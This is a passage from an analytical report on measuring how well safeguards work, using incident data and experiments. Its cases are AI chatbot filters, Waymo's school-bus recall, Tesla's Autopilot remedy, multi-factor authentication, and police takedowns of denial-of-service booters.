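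One common measure is the reporting odds ratio. *SurVigilance* (2025), which describes software for downloading these reports, includes it among several methods that start from a table of two rows and two columns. For AI agents, the table might look like this:

| | Reports of wrongful payments | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with an approval step | 10 | 90 |
| Agents without one | 100 | 300 |

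reporting odds ratio = (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (100 ÷ 300) = 0.33

Wrongful payments make up a smaller share of reports about agents with an approval step than of reports about agents without one, as we'd expect if the step prevents them. We can make this comparison without figures on exposure. If agents with an approval step get half as much press coverage, all the numbers in their row halve and the ratio stays the same.

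The same arithmetic makes the ratio a poor measure of safeguards. If an approval step prevented half the harms of every kind, both numbers in its row would halve and the ratio wouldn't change, so the analyst would see no effect. The ratio can also change when wrongful payments haven't. If a privacy scandal adds 90 reports about agents with an approval step, their row becomes 10 and 180, the ratio drops to 0.17, and the step looks twice as good at preventing wrongful payments.

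Drug-safety researchers call an unusual ratio a "signal", meaning a reason to look more closely. An AI regulator could use the ratio in the same way, for example to notice that one company's agents attract an unusual share of reports about deleted files. The regulator shouldn't use it to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents.

### Testing a result for hidden bias

Analysts can look for bias with a negative control, an outcome that the safeguard can't affect. A's filter against medical advice shouldn't change how often A overcharges its customers. Suppose reports of overcharging went from 20 to 18 a month on A and from 20 to 30 on B. The same formula gives:

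1 − (18 ÷ 20) ÷ (30 ÷ 20) = 40%

The filter appears to have reduced overcharging by the same proportion as dangerous medical advice. Something else, such as slower growth or a worse complaints page, most likely held down A's reports, so the filter's apparent 40% effect on medical advice is probably not real either. The result for medical advice would be much more convincing if reports of overcharging had risen by half on both platforms.

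The earlier finding that ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication were less likely to pay the ransom is an accidental negative control, since this safeguard doesn't unlock files. But a good negative control has to share the biases of the main result. Newspapers that often report dangerous medical advice may ignore overcharging, in which case using overcharging as the control wouldn't reveal a bias in press coverage.

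Another check is to ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. The E-value answers this with a single number. For a risk ratio (RR) below 1:

E-value = 1/RR + √(1/RR × (1/RR − 1))

A safeguard that appears to halve the risk has a risk ratio of 0.5, so the E-value is 2 + √(2 × 1), or about 3.4. If the hidden factor were good management, it would have to be at least 3.4 times as common among companies with the safeguard, and also make incidents at least 3.4 times less likely, to account for the entire result. If either figure were lower, the other would have to be higher.

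Whether 3.4 is reassuring depends on what else differs between the companies. If both links were 3, they could distort the result by a factor of at most (3 × 3) ÷ (3 + 3 − 1), or 1.8. The true risk ratio could then be as high as 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, an effectiveness of 10%. Well-managed companies could plausibly be three times as likely to require approval for payments, but it is less plausible that good management alone also cuts wrongful payments to a third.

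Analysts should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. For A and B, the interval calculated from single months includes the value for no effect, so this E-value is 1, the lowest possible, and no confounder is needed to explain the result.

The E-value accounts only for confounding. If companies with a safeguard report half as large a share of their incidents as other companies do, a safeguard that does nothing will appear to have a risk ratio of 0.5, whatever the E-value. Differences in reporting are probably a bigger problem than confounding for incident databases, and a study that presents a high E-value without discussing reporting deserves suspicion.

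### Experiments that developers can run

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by deciding at random which users get a safeguard. With enough users, the groups with and without the safeguard will be alike in everything else, including things nobody measured.

Developers often release features gradually, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If they choose the order at random, the users still waiting are the comparison group. This makes the experiment easier to defend, because everyone eventually gets the safeguard and the developer may not have been able to release it to everyone at once. If the developer starts with volunteers or its most trusted customers, the comparison has the same confounding as any other non-randomized comparison.

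Outside researchers can send a chatbot test messages and see what it blocks, but they can't run an experiment that turns off the filter for half of its users, or count the harm that follows. The best evidence on whether a safeguard works will therefore usually belong to a company that wants it to look good.

Random assignment doesn't fix the problem of detection. Suppose A gives its filter to a random half of its users, and without any filter each half would produce 30 reports in December. The filter really prevents 60% of the harm, so the filtered half should produce 12. But the filter also makes A notice 1.5 times as many incidents there, so staff record 18:

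1 − 18/30 = 40%

The experiment gives the same wrong answer as the comparison with B unless A looks equally hard for harm in both halves. A could have reviewers read a random sample of conversations from each half without knowing which half each came from. It could also have the filter flag conversations for review in the unfiltered half without blocking anything.

Testing a safeguard against a rare harm takes a very large experiment. Suppose a chatbot gives 20 harmful replies per million conversations, and a filter halves that rate. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer would need to observe about 70 harmful replies in total, which would take roughly 2.3 million conversations with the filter and as many without it. A large developer could do this quickly. For a harm 100 times rarer, it would need about 470 million conversations altogether, and no rollout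 can show whether a safeguard prevents a catastrophe that has never happened.

If attackers move from the guarded half of users to the unguarded half, the experiment exaggerates the safeguard's benefit, just as displacement distorts comparisons between companies. Developers can reduce this by randomising whole countries or platforms. They can also test for it by guarding 10% of users in some places and 90% in others, then checking whether unguarded users suffer more harm where more users are guarded. A month-long trial also can't show what attackers will have learned after a year.

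### Checking incident-based estimates against experiments

The argument over whether incident reports can measure a safeguard's effect is partly empirical. Independent analysts could estimate the effect of a safeguard from incident reports alone, then compare their estimate with the result of a developer's randomised rollout. They would have to commit to a method and a number before seeing the developer's result, because the table for A and B shows how easily someone could pick a method that matches it. No such comparison for an AI safeguard appears to be public as of October 2026.

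One safeguard wouldn't be enough, since two wrong methods can agree by luck. Twenty would be informative. For each one, we can calculate a bias factor:

bias factor = risk ratio from incident reports ÷ risk ratio from the experiment

For A's filter, the comparison with B gave a risk ratio of 0.6. An experiment in which researchers looked equally hard for harm in both halves would give 0.4, so the bias factor is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the factor was between 1.3 and 1.7 for all 20 safeguards, analysts could correct for it. A new estimate of 0.6 from incident reports would then mean that the safeguard reduced harm by between 54% and 65%, which is precise enough to act on. If the factor ranged from 0.5 to 3, the same estimate could mean anything from an 80% reduction in harm to a 20% increase, and people who use incident reports only to get ideas for safeguards would be right to do so.

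The answer may well differ by type of harm. Incident reports are more likely to show a safeguard's effect on frequent, visible errors, such as wrong refunds, than on private conversations about suicide or on fraud that people take care to hide. The 20 safeguards should therefore include some for each of these types of harm.

The main obstacle is that only developers can run the experiments, and they have little reason to publish one in which a safeguard failed. A regulator could require large developers to register each randomised rollout of a safeguard before it starts and report the result. The regulator could then give the matching incident reports to outside analysts. This would add little work for developers, because they would be running most of the rollouts anyway.

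## What happened after software fixes to self-driving and driver-assistance systems

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if it repairs every car with a software update. If the problem seems to continue, NHTSA can open a "recall query" to find out whether the fix worked. It has opened one for Waymo's driverless taxis, which kept passing stopped school buses. It opened another for Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In both cases, NHTSA is using incident reports to judge a fix to an AI system already in use.

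### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

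Waymo's engineers found a cause that same month, and the company explains it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release dated 20 August changed how they predict other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The first case Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus.

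Waymo installed a software fix in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It linked 12 police citations to the defect and knew of no collisions. Its chief safety officer claimed the cars were now better than human drivers in this respect, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

The August release can't explain every violation. Atlanta's public schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so at least one of them probably happened before that release. Even if the correction removed the defect completely, violations with other causes could continue.

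### What the cameras on Austin's buses recorded

Most of the evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where school bus cameras record vehicles that pass an extended stop arm. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter the school district's lawyers sent Waymo on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours.

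The lawyers pointed out that five of the 19 cases came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. But Waymo didn't finish installing the correction until 17 November, so some or all of those five cars may still have had the old software, which weakens the evidence against the correction. Waymo knows which version each car was running. If all five had the old one, they would be slight evidence that the correction worked.

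The later violations are harder to dismiss. The district had counted 20 by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, and at least 22 by 19 December, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. Two more on 12 and 14 January would bring the total to 24, but Education Week (2026) gives 23 for late January.

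The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the 12 January case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. This happened at 7:55 a.m., within the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid.

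Referring a question to a human assistant is a safeguard, but here it seems to have made things worse, since the car had already stopped. Waymo's November correction was meant to keep cars from driving on when their software classified them as being in the way. It would not prevent a human assistant from giving a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The Austin counts allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The 19 violations happened over about 13 weeks of school. If the total of 24 is right, another five followed in the eight weeks to 14 January, though schools were probably closed for about three of those weeks for Thanksgiving and Christmas.

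| | Violations | Weeks | Violations per week | Fall in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of school year to 20 November | 19 | 13 | 1.5 | – |
| 21 November to 14 January, all weeks | 5 | 8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 21 November to 14 January, school weeks only | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 32% |

The 32% figure is fairer because violations can happen only when school buses are running. But it is based on five cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 74% to a rise of about 83%. Austin's figures therefore show that violations continued after the correction, but not whether it helped.

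The cameras are still a much steadier measure than news coverage, because they keep recording whether or not journalists are interested. They also record violations by other vehicles. Austin has reported thousands of stop-arm violations this school year, most by human drivers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

An analyst could use the human drivers as a comparison group. Suppose their recorded violations fell by 40% over the same eight weeks, mostly because of the holidays. Waymo's fell by 57%, so 43% remained, compared with 60% for the humans:

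1 − 0.43 ÷ 0.60 = 28%

This adjusts for holidays, broken cameras and cancelled bus routes without the analyst having to know about any of them. It doesn't adjust for changes in how much Waymo drives in Austin. For that, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars meet a school bus there. Waymo seems to have the data, since Education Week reports the company's figure of thousands of school bus encounters a week.

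A copy of a Verge article on The Verge Today (2026) suggests that most known Waymo school bus incidents come from Austin partly because the city recently put cameras on its buses. Those cameras can't show what happens in other cities or what happened in Austin before they were installed. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman asks whether Waymo's cars had been causing such incidents all along without anyone catching them.

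AIID would not help with any of these calculations, because it records the 19 violations in Reuters' *US probes reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times* (2025) as a single incident.

### Why "most came after the fix" doesn't settle the matter

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said it did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

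Query RQ26006 is the start of an inquiry, not a finding. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query doesn't give the total number of incidents. A majority could mean 11 out of 20 or 190 out of 200.

The period after the correction was also much longer. Going by a typical school calendar, there were about 13 school weeks before it and 35 between then and the query. Suppose violations had started out at Austin's rate of 1.5 a week:

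- If the correction did nothing, there would be about 20 violations before it and 53 after it.
- If it prevented 60% of violations, there would be about 20 before it and 21 after it.

In both cases, most incidents come after the correction. On these assumptions, this would still be true if the correction had reduced the weekly incident rate by as much as 63% (1 − 13/35).

But Waymo's defence makes the November correction look less effective. If the violations stopped in March along with the citations, nearly all of the later incidents must have happened in the 12 to 15 school weeks between mid-November and March. For these to outnumber the incidents from the 13 weeks before the correction, the weekly rate could have fallen by at most about 13% (1 − 13/15), and it may have risen. This would suggest that the November correction achieved little and a later change worked better.

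That conclusion depends on citations being a good guide to violations. Police can cite a car only if someone recorded the violation and passed the evidence on, so violations may have continued after March without citations. People were also looking harder for violations by then. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to document similar incidents by 20 January, and Waymo probably had better records of recent weeks than of the previous spring. Better detection after the correction would make the correction look less effective than it was.

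The fleet also changed. According to NHTSA (2026), the December recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and a June 2026 recall over construction zones covered 3,871. The new query covers 2,895. These numbers don't measure how many miles the cars drove on school mornings, so they can't replace a count of encounters with buses.

The correction is even harder to judge on its own because the November release also made other changes to how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and the cars have kept receiving new releases since. By the autumn of 2026, comparisons were between the old software and whatever had replaced the November version.

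NHTSA could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of violations and school bus encounters for each month and software version. If violations per encounter fell in November, the correction probably helped. If the rate fell only in March, a later update or better remote assistance is a more likely reason.

Construction zones may become a similar case. Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June 2026 and resumed freeway driving nine days later. In November, California barred the company from freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June remedy seems to have failed, but it is hard to be sure without the incident dates, and the new recall may concern a different fault.

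### Tesla's Autopilot and a direct test of the remedy

Tesla's recall of Autopilot covered about two million vehicles. NHTSA had identified at least 13 crashes with deaths in which drivers appeared to have misused the system in foreseeable ways. In December 2023, Tesla accepted that its controls might not be enough to prevent such misuse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy:

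| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers turn off the steering by accident and don't notice that they have to steer | An optional setting that turns off steering and speed control together, so that the car slows down noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter checks on attention near traffic lights and stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention right after switching Autopilot on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
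| Drivers ignore repeated warnings | A one-week suspension from Autopilot after three or five forced shut-offs |
| Drivers overlook the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy for recall 23V838 was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost grip on a slippery road; and in five, the driver had accidentally turned off the automated steering.

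The cars still had twenty crashes after the remedy, but we can't tell from that count how many they would have had without it.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the date each car received the remedy and the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. Because the cars didn't all get the update on the same day, analysts could use this information to compare the two groups in the same week, when the weather and traffic were much the same. The comparison would still have some confounding, since drivers who put off updates may be careless in other ways too.

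NHTSA also tested the remedy directly. Engineers at its test centre covered the driver-facing camera and compared when the car began to warn an inattentive driver before and after the update. They could not identify any difference.

This test does not require mileage figures or assumptions about which crashes get reported. It also reveals a specific weakness that the crash counts could not, because crash reports rarely show whether a warning came too late.

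But the test was preliminary and covered one condition, and the remedy may work better when the camera can see the driver. Even a clear improvement in the test would not have shown how many crashes the remedy prevents, because an earlier warning prevents a crash only if the driver reacts to it.

The optional setting was off by default in cars that received the update, and NHTSA found that drivers could switch it on or off even while driving. Its effect across the fleet therefore depends on how many drivers use it, as with CAST's aviation measures. NHTSA asked Tesla for a weekly count of cars with the setting on, which an analyst would need to tell whether the safeguard is weak or drivers aren't using it.

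Tesla also adjusted how sensitively the car monitors drivers right after they switch Autopilot on, so the remedy changed over time. It released another update, outside the recall, to reduce crashes on wet roads. If those crashes had then become rarer, the drop would have looked like an effect of the recall in a simple comparison.

The public can't see how Tesla answered. Its first response, in July 2024, was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). That August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla another week to answer one of the questions. As of November 2026, NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion.

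### What the crash reports cover

Most of the 20 Tesla crashes reached NHTSA through its Standing General Order of 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The order partly solves underreporting, because companies can't choose to withhold embarrassing crashes. For example, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

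A typical crash report has less detail than an analyst would want. One example, reproduced on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives the month, the vehicle, the city, the speed, whether the automated system was on, and a short account with the street names removed. The vehicle, a Waymo car, was stopped at a red light when it and an SUV collided. Such crashes belong in the data, but analysts can learn little about the car's safeguards from many of them.

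The order also covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a driverless taxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, even if it comes close to a child. This is why so much of the evidence on school buses came from the school districts.

The reporting rules can change too. School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026) reports that the federal requirements were loosened and that critics objected. Analysts who compare two periods should therefore count only crashes that would have been reportable under both sets of rules.

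### Why crashes per mile don't measure a single safeguard

Waymo claims 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR. Waymo also states the second figure as twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes. NPR reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also found Waymo's cars to be safer than human drivers.

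A comparison of crashes per mile is good evidence on whether replacing human drivers with Waymo cars reduces crashes, if the human figures come from similar roads and count similar crashes. Figures for serious crashes are probably more reliable, because police records miss some minor crashes between human drivers, but Waymo has to report many of its own.

But the 92% reduction in crashes compared with human drivers measures the whole system: the sensors, the driving software, the remote assistants, and Waymo's choice of where and when to drive. It doesn't show whether any one safeguard works. If a company added a useless safeguard to a car that already had 92% fewer crashes than human drivers, the car would still have 92% fewer.

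Crash rates can also miss a failed safeguard. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the school bus defect, so its crash rate would have been the same with or without the correction. The claim that its cars now pass school buses less often than human drivers do doesn't show that the November update worked either, because it might have been true before the update.

Even with perfect data, the effect of one update may be too small to find in the overall crash rate. Suppose Waymo's cars have one injury crash per million miles, and an update prevents 5% of these crashes. Analysts would need about 6,000 crashes before the update and nearly as many after it to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two million miles a week, that would take more than 50 years before the update and more than 50 years after it.

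Analysts need fewer crashes if they count only the kind that the update is supposed to prevent. If a tenth of crashes happen at left turns and the update halves those, it again prevents 5% of all crashes, but analysts need only about 70 left-turn crashes in total to detect the change. At the same mileage, collecting that many would still take about nine years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

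## How long measured protection has lasted against attackers

Nobody intended Waymo's cars to drive past school buses, but people who cause harm on purpose can also learn to get round a safeguard. The theory of adaptation doesn't predict how long this takes. Researchers have good measurements for two older problems, stolen passwords and paid attacks on websites, because they could estimate how many attacks there were. There is much less evidence on the misuse of AI.

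### Stolen passwords

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated how well multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected business accounts between 22 April and 22 September 2022. They work for Microsoft, which runs the login system they studied.

Many people whose accounts are taken over change their password and tell nobody, so counting reports would underestimate the number of takeovers. The researchers borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to estimate illegal drug use. Specialists went through the logs of accounts with suspicious activity and confirmed which ones an intruder had entered. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of the accounts taken over the specialists had found, and scaled up the specialists' count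 to estimate the total.

| | Accounts with MFA | Accounts without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers confirmed by specialists | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of all takeovers | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Estimated total takeovers | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts taken over | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

effectiveness = 1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071 = 99.2%

Sampling error has little effect on the result, which would still be about 98.9% even if both samples were off in the direction least favourable to MFA. The study also reports that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but so did about 99% of accounts without it, so most of the accounts with MFA would probably have stayed secure anyway.

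The bigger worry is that the specialists looked only at accounts with suspicious activity, so they may have missed intruders who got past MFA and then behaved much like the owner. The companies also chose whether to use MFA, and the ones that did may have been more careful in general.

A second part of the study avoids some of these problems. Among 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, the researchers found 7,861 that had MFA and where an attacker had tried to use the password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message stopped 98.3%, and Microsoft's own app stopped 99.0%. The paper describes text messages as 40.8% less effective, but the app's failure rate is what differs by that much. It was just under 1%, about 41% lower than the 1.66% for text messages.

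These results cover five months, so they can't show decay by themselves. However, Meyer and colleagues mention an older figure that allows a rough comparison. The share of compromised accounts that had MFA rose from 0.1% in 2019 to 0.83% in 2022, or about eightfold.

Wider adoption of MFA explains much of this apparent decay. Adoption grew by more than 400% over the same period, so at least five times as many accounts had MFA. If the number of accounts without it stayed about the same, the risk to an account with MFA, relative to one without it, rose by a factor of at most about 1.7 (8.4 ÷ 5). Because 99.9% is a rounded number, that factor could be from about 1.1 to 3.3. Even at 3.3, effectiveness would have fallen only from about 99.8% to 99.2%. MFA therefore seems to have kept nearly all of its effectiveness over the three years.

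That average may not hold for a company that skilled attackers have singled out. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which MFA and similar login checks stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of attacks. Here is an invented example that uses Google's percentages:

- If 90% of attacks are automated, 9% are bulk phishing and 1% are targeted, 0.6% of attacks get through.
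- If the mix shifts to 50%, 40% and 10%, 4% get through.

Nearly seven times as many attacks succeed in the second case, although attackers have invented no new techniques and MFA works as well as before against each kind of attack. An analyst with only the overall figure might conclude that someone had broken MFA.

Attackers can also get around MFA with a fake login page that passes the victim's password and code to the real site while the code is still valid. Some newer forms of MFA prevent this because the login works only on the genuine site. The 2022 figures are weak evidence of how well ordinary codes work where such pages are common, so a company that relies on text messages today may no longer get the 98.3% protection. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that people had begun to question whether MFA was still effective.

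### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called "booters" sell these attacks, often for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Police have shut down booters repeatedly since 2018. These takedowns show how fast a criminal market recovers, and researchers have measured them unusually well. They can't predict how long a filter will last, because a filter keeps running after it is introduced and a takedown is a one-off action.

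The measurements are good because researchers run decoy servers. Booters often enlarge their floods by bouncing traffic off other people's badly configured servers, which the decoys imitate. When a booter tries to use one, the decoy records the intended victim without passing on the flood. Researchers can therefore count attacks without relying on victims or journalists to report them.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) modelled weekly attacks between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for the season and the rising trend. It found five periods in which attacks fell well below the expected level. The last column below spreads each fall over a full year, assuming that the normal number of attacks is steady and that attackers don't compensate with extra attacks afterwards.

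| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Sentencing linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 1.4% |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| One of the makers of the Mirai attack software receives a further sentence, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 6.2% |
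| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |

Some of these matches may be coincidences, because the researchers identified the falls first and then looked for events that might explain them. The deepest fall followed a sentencing, but they found no consistent effect of well-publicised court cases.

The figures for individual countries strengthen the case that the takedowns reduced attacks. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks dropped in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not significantly in Russia, where booter users had less reason to fear arrest. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, which Collier and colleagues think was revenge on the Dutch police for leading the operation. Someone who looked only at the Netherlands would have concluded that the takedown increased attacks.

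### A bigger takedown with a shorter effect

On 14 December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. They seized another 13 in May 2023. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the results with four independent datasets. Some of these researchers had helped the police monitor and rank booters beforehand, which gave them unusually good access but also a stake in the operation.

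They estimated the fall after the first wave at 20–40% and found that it lasted about six weeks at most. They describe this as about as long as in 2018, although the earlier study had measured ten weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. The percentages below are calculated from their models' coefficients, and a question mark means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero change.

| Source of the attack counts | First wave, December 2022 | Second wave, May 2023 | Christmas 2021, no takedown |
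|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys run from Cambridge | −39% | +27% (?) | −37% |
| A second network of decoys | −43% | −33% (?) | +24% (?) |
| Customers of the security company NETSCOUT (attack types typical of booters) | −16% | +2.5% (?) | −18% |
| Totals that booters publish themselves | −13% | 0% (?) | −9% (?) |

The last column shows that in two of the four datasets, attacks fell by about as much the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. This weakens the evidence that the police action reduced attacks. Vu and colleagues still think the first wave had an effect, because attacks fell significantly in all four datasets that time, but they accept that their estimate may include the effect of the holidays as well as the takedown and is therefore an upper limit. That seems right, and two years of data are not much for working out how attacks usually change at Christmas.

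The rows marked "no clear effect" for May 2023 also differ in how large an effect they rule out. The booters' own totals and the NETSCOUT data are steady enough to make a fall of more than about 10% unlikely. Data from the second network of decoys are so noisy that the interval runs from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. Based on all these data, the second wave probably had little effect, but the decoy data alone couldn't have ruled out a large one.

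Of the 48 booters whose domains were seized in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Nine booters were in both waves, and by the second they typically needed only an hour between registering a new domain and reopening. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, which might mean that owners were moving out of the FBI's reach. The second wave included only 13 domains, so the drop could also be chance.

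How successful the operation looks depends on the outcome measured. The reopened sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones had, but the number of attacks worldwide recovered within weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that this displacement happened because new booters took over the business or customers switched to other services or methods. If the police had judged the operation only by traffic to the booters they had targeted, they could have claimed a large and lasting success.

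A change in attackers' methods can also mislead researchers. After the December 2018 takedown, the decoys showed attacks levelling off, but from March 2019 the booters' own totals kept growing. Collier and colleagues believe that sellers were moving to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic straight at the victim. The decoys can't detect such attacks, so anyone who relied on them alone would have thought the takedown worked for longer than it did.

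The attack counts also don't measure everything the police achieved. Twenty-three of the booters in the first wave never returned, and some owners wrote that the business had become too risky. Forum users no longer seemed to believe that booters were legal. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the researchers' blog post about the study on Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that it would be a win if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of a casual tool for teenagers. On this view, the aim is to keep the market unstable, which requires police to continue takedowns indefinitely.

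### Which measures lasted longer

Google adverts bought by Britain's National Crime Agency were the cheapest measure in these studies and may have been one of the most durable. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the adverts appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, and warned them that such attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, this cost only a few thousand pounds.

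Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the United States, where the adverts didn't run. They scaled both series to start at 100 and measured how steeply each one rose:

| | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| While the adverts ran | −0.1 | 6.8 |

In 2017, attacks on the UK grew about 60% as fast as attacks on the United States. At that ratio, the UK's slope during the campaign would have been about 4.1 (0.6 × the US slope of 6.8), but attacks on the UK stopped growing. This comparison covers only two countries, so something else about Britain in those months might explain the difference. The two studies share several researchers but disagree about how long the effect lasted. The earlier study calls the reduction lasting, while the later one describes the effect as vanishing soon after the adverts ended. The later description fits the data better,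 since attacks on the UK stayed flat until August 2018 and then jumped.

The effects of the adverts and the forum closure outlasted those of the Webstresser takedown, probably because people were less able or less willing to work around them. A booter's owner can replace a domain in an hour for a few dollars, but a forum where thousands of customers already look for booters is much harder to replace. The rival forum that opened a few months later had attracted only about 800 members by the time it closed. The adverts reached people who weren't yet customers and who may never have cared enough to look for a way round.

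Payment methods seem to work similarly. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS, a booter that had to stop taking PayPal. Only 11% of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. vDOS probably stayed profitable, but most of those customers didn't think learning a new way to pay was worth the trouble.

Some measures had effects beyond their target. After the Webstresser takedown, the two largest booters kept running but also carried out fewer attacks for a while, apparently because the news had put off some of their customers. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. The opposite, displacement, happened in December 2018, when the FBI closed two of the three biggest booters and the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. So we can't safely assume whether a measure will help or harm in places it doesn't target.

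Judging from these cases, a safeguard seems likely to last longer if attackers have to do new work each time they get round it. MFA is fairly good at forcing this, because a thief with a million stolen passwords still has to trick each victim separately. A safeguard doesn't last as well if one discovery defeats it everywhere, as when someone finds a sentence that gets any request past a chatbot's filter and posts it online. Attackers can also use routes that a safeguard doesn't cover. The chip in a payment card makes a counterfeit hard to use in a shop, but it can't protect a card number typed into a website.

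How long protection lasts also depends on the type of attacker. Casual customers gave up when booters became inconvenient to find, while the smaller group that stayed was much harder to discourage. Traffic to the reopened booters fell by 70% after the second wave but recovered within two weeks. A safeguard tested mostly on casual misuse could therefore look durable and still do little against the people who cause the most damage.

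### Why AI misuse is harder to measure

Nobody has a count of AI-enabled attacks as good as the count of booter attacks from decoys. Mengesha and colleagues' method divides harm by exposure, and applying it to deliberate misuse shows how the lack of a comparable count affects the analysis.

Their first case is AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. A language model found one matching incident in AIID for the year to October 2024 and two for the following year. That was far too few, so the researchers turned to annual reports by the telecoms company Verizon, which collects breach data from investigators, police and insurers. Breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

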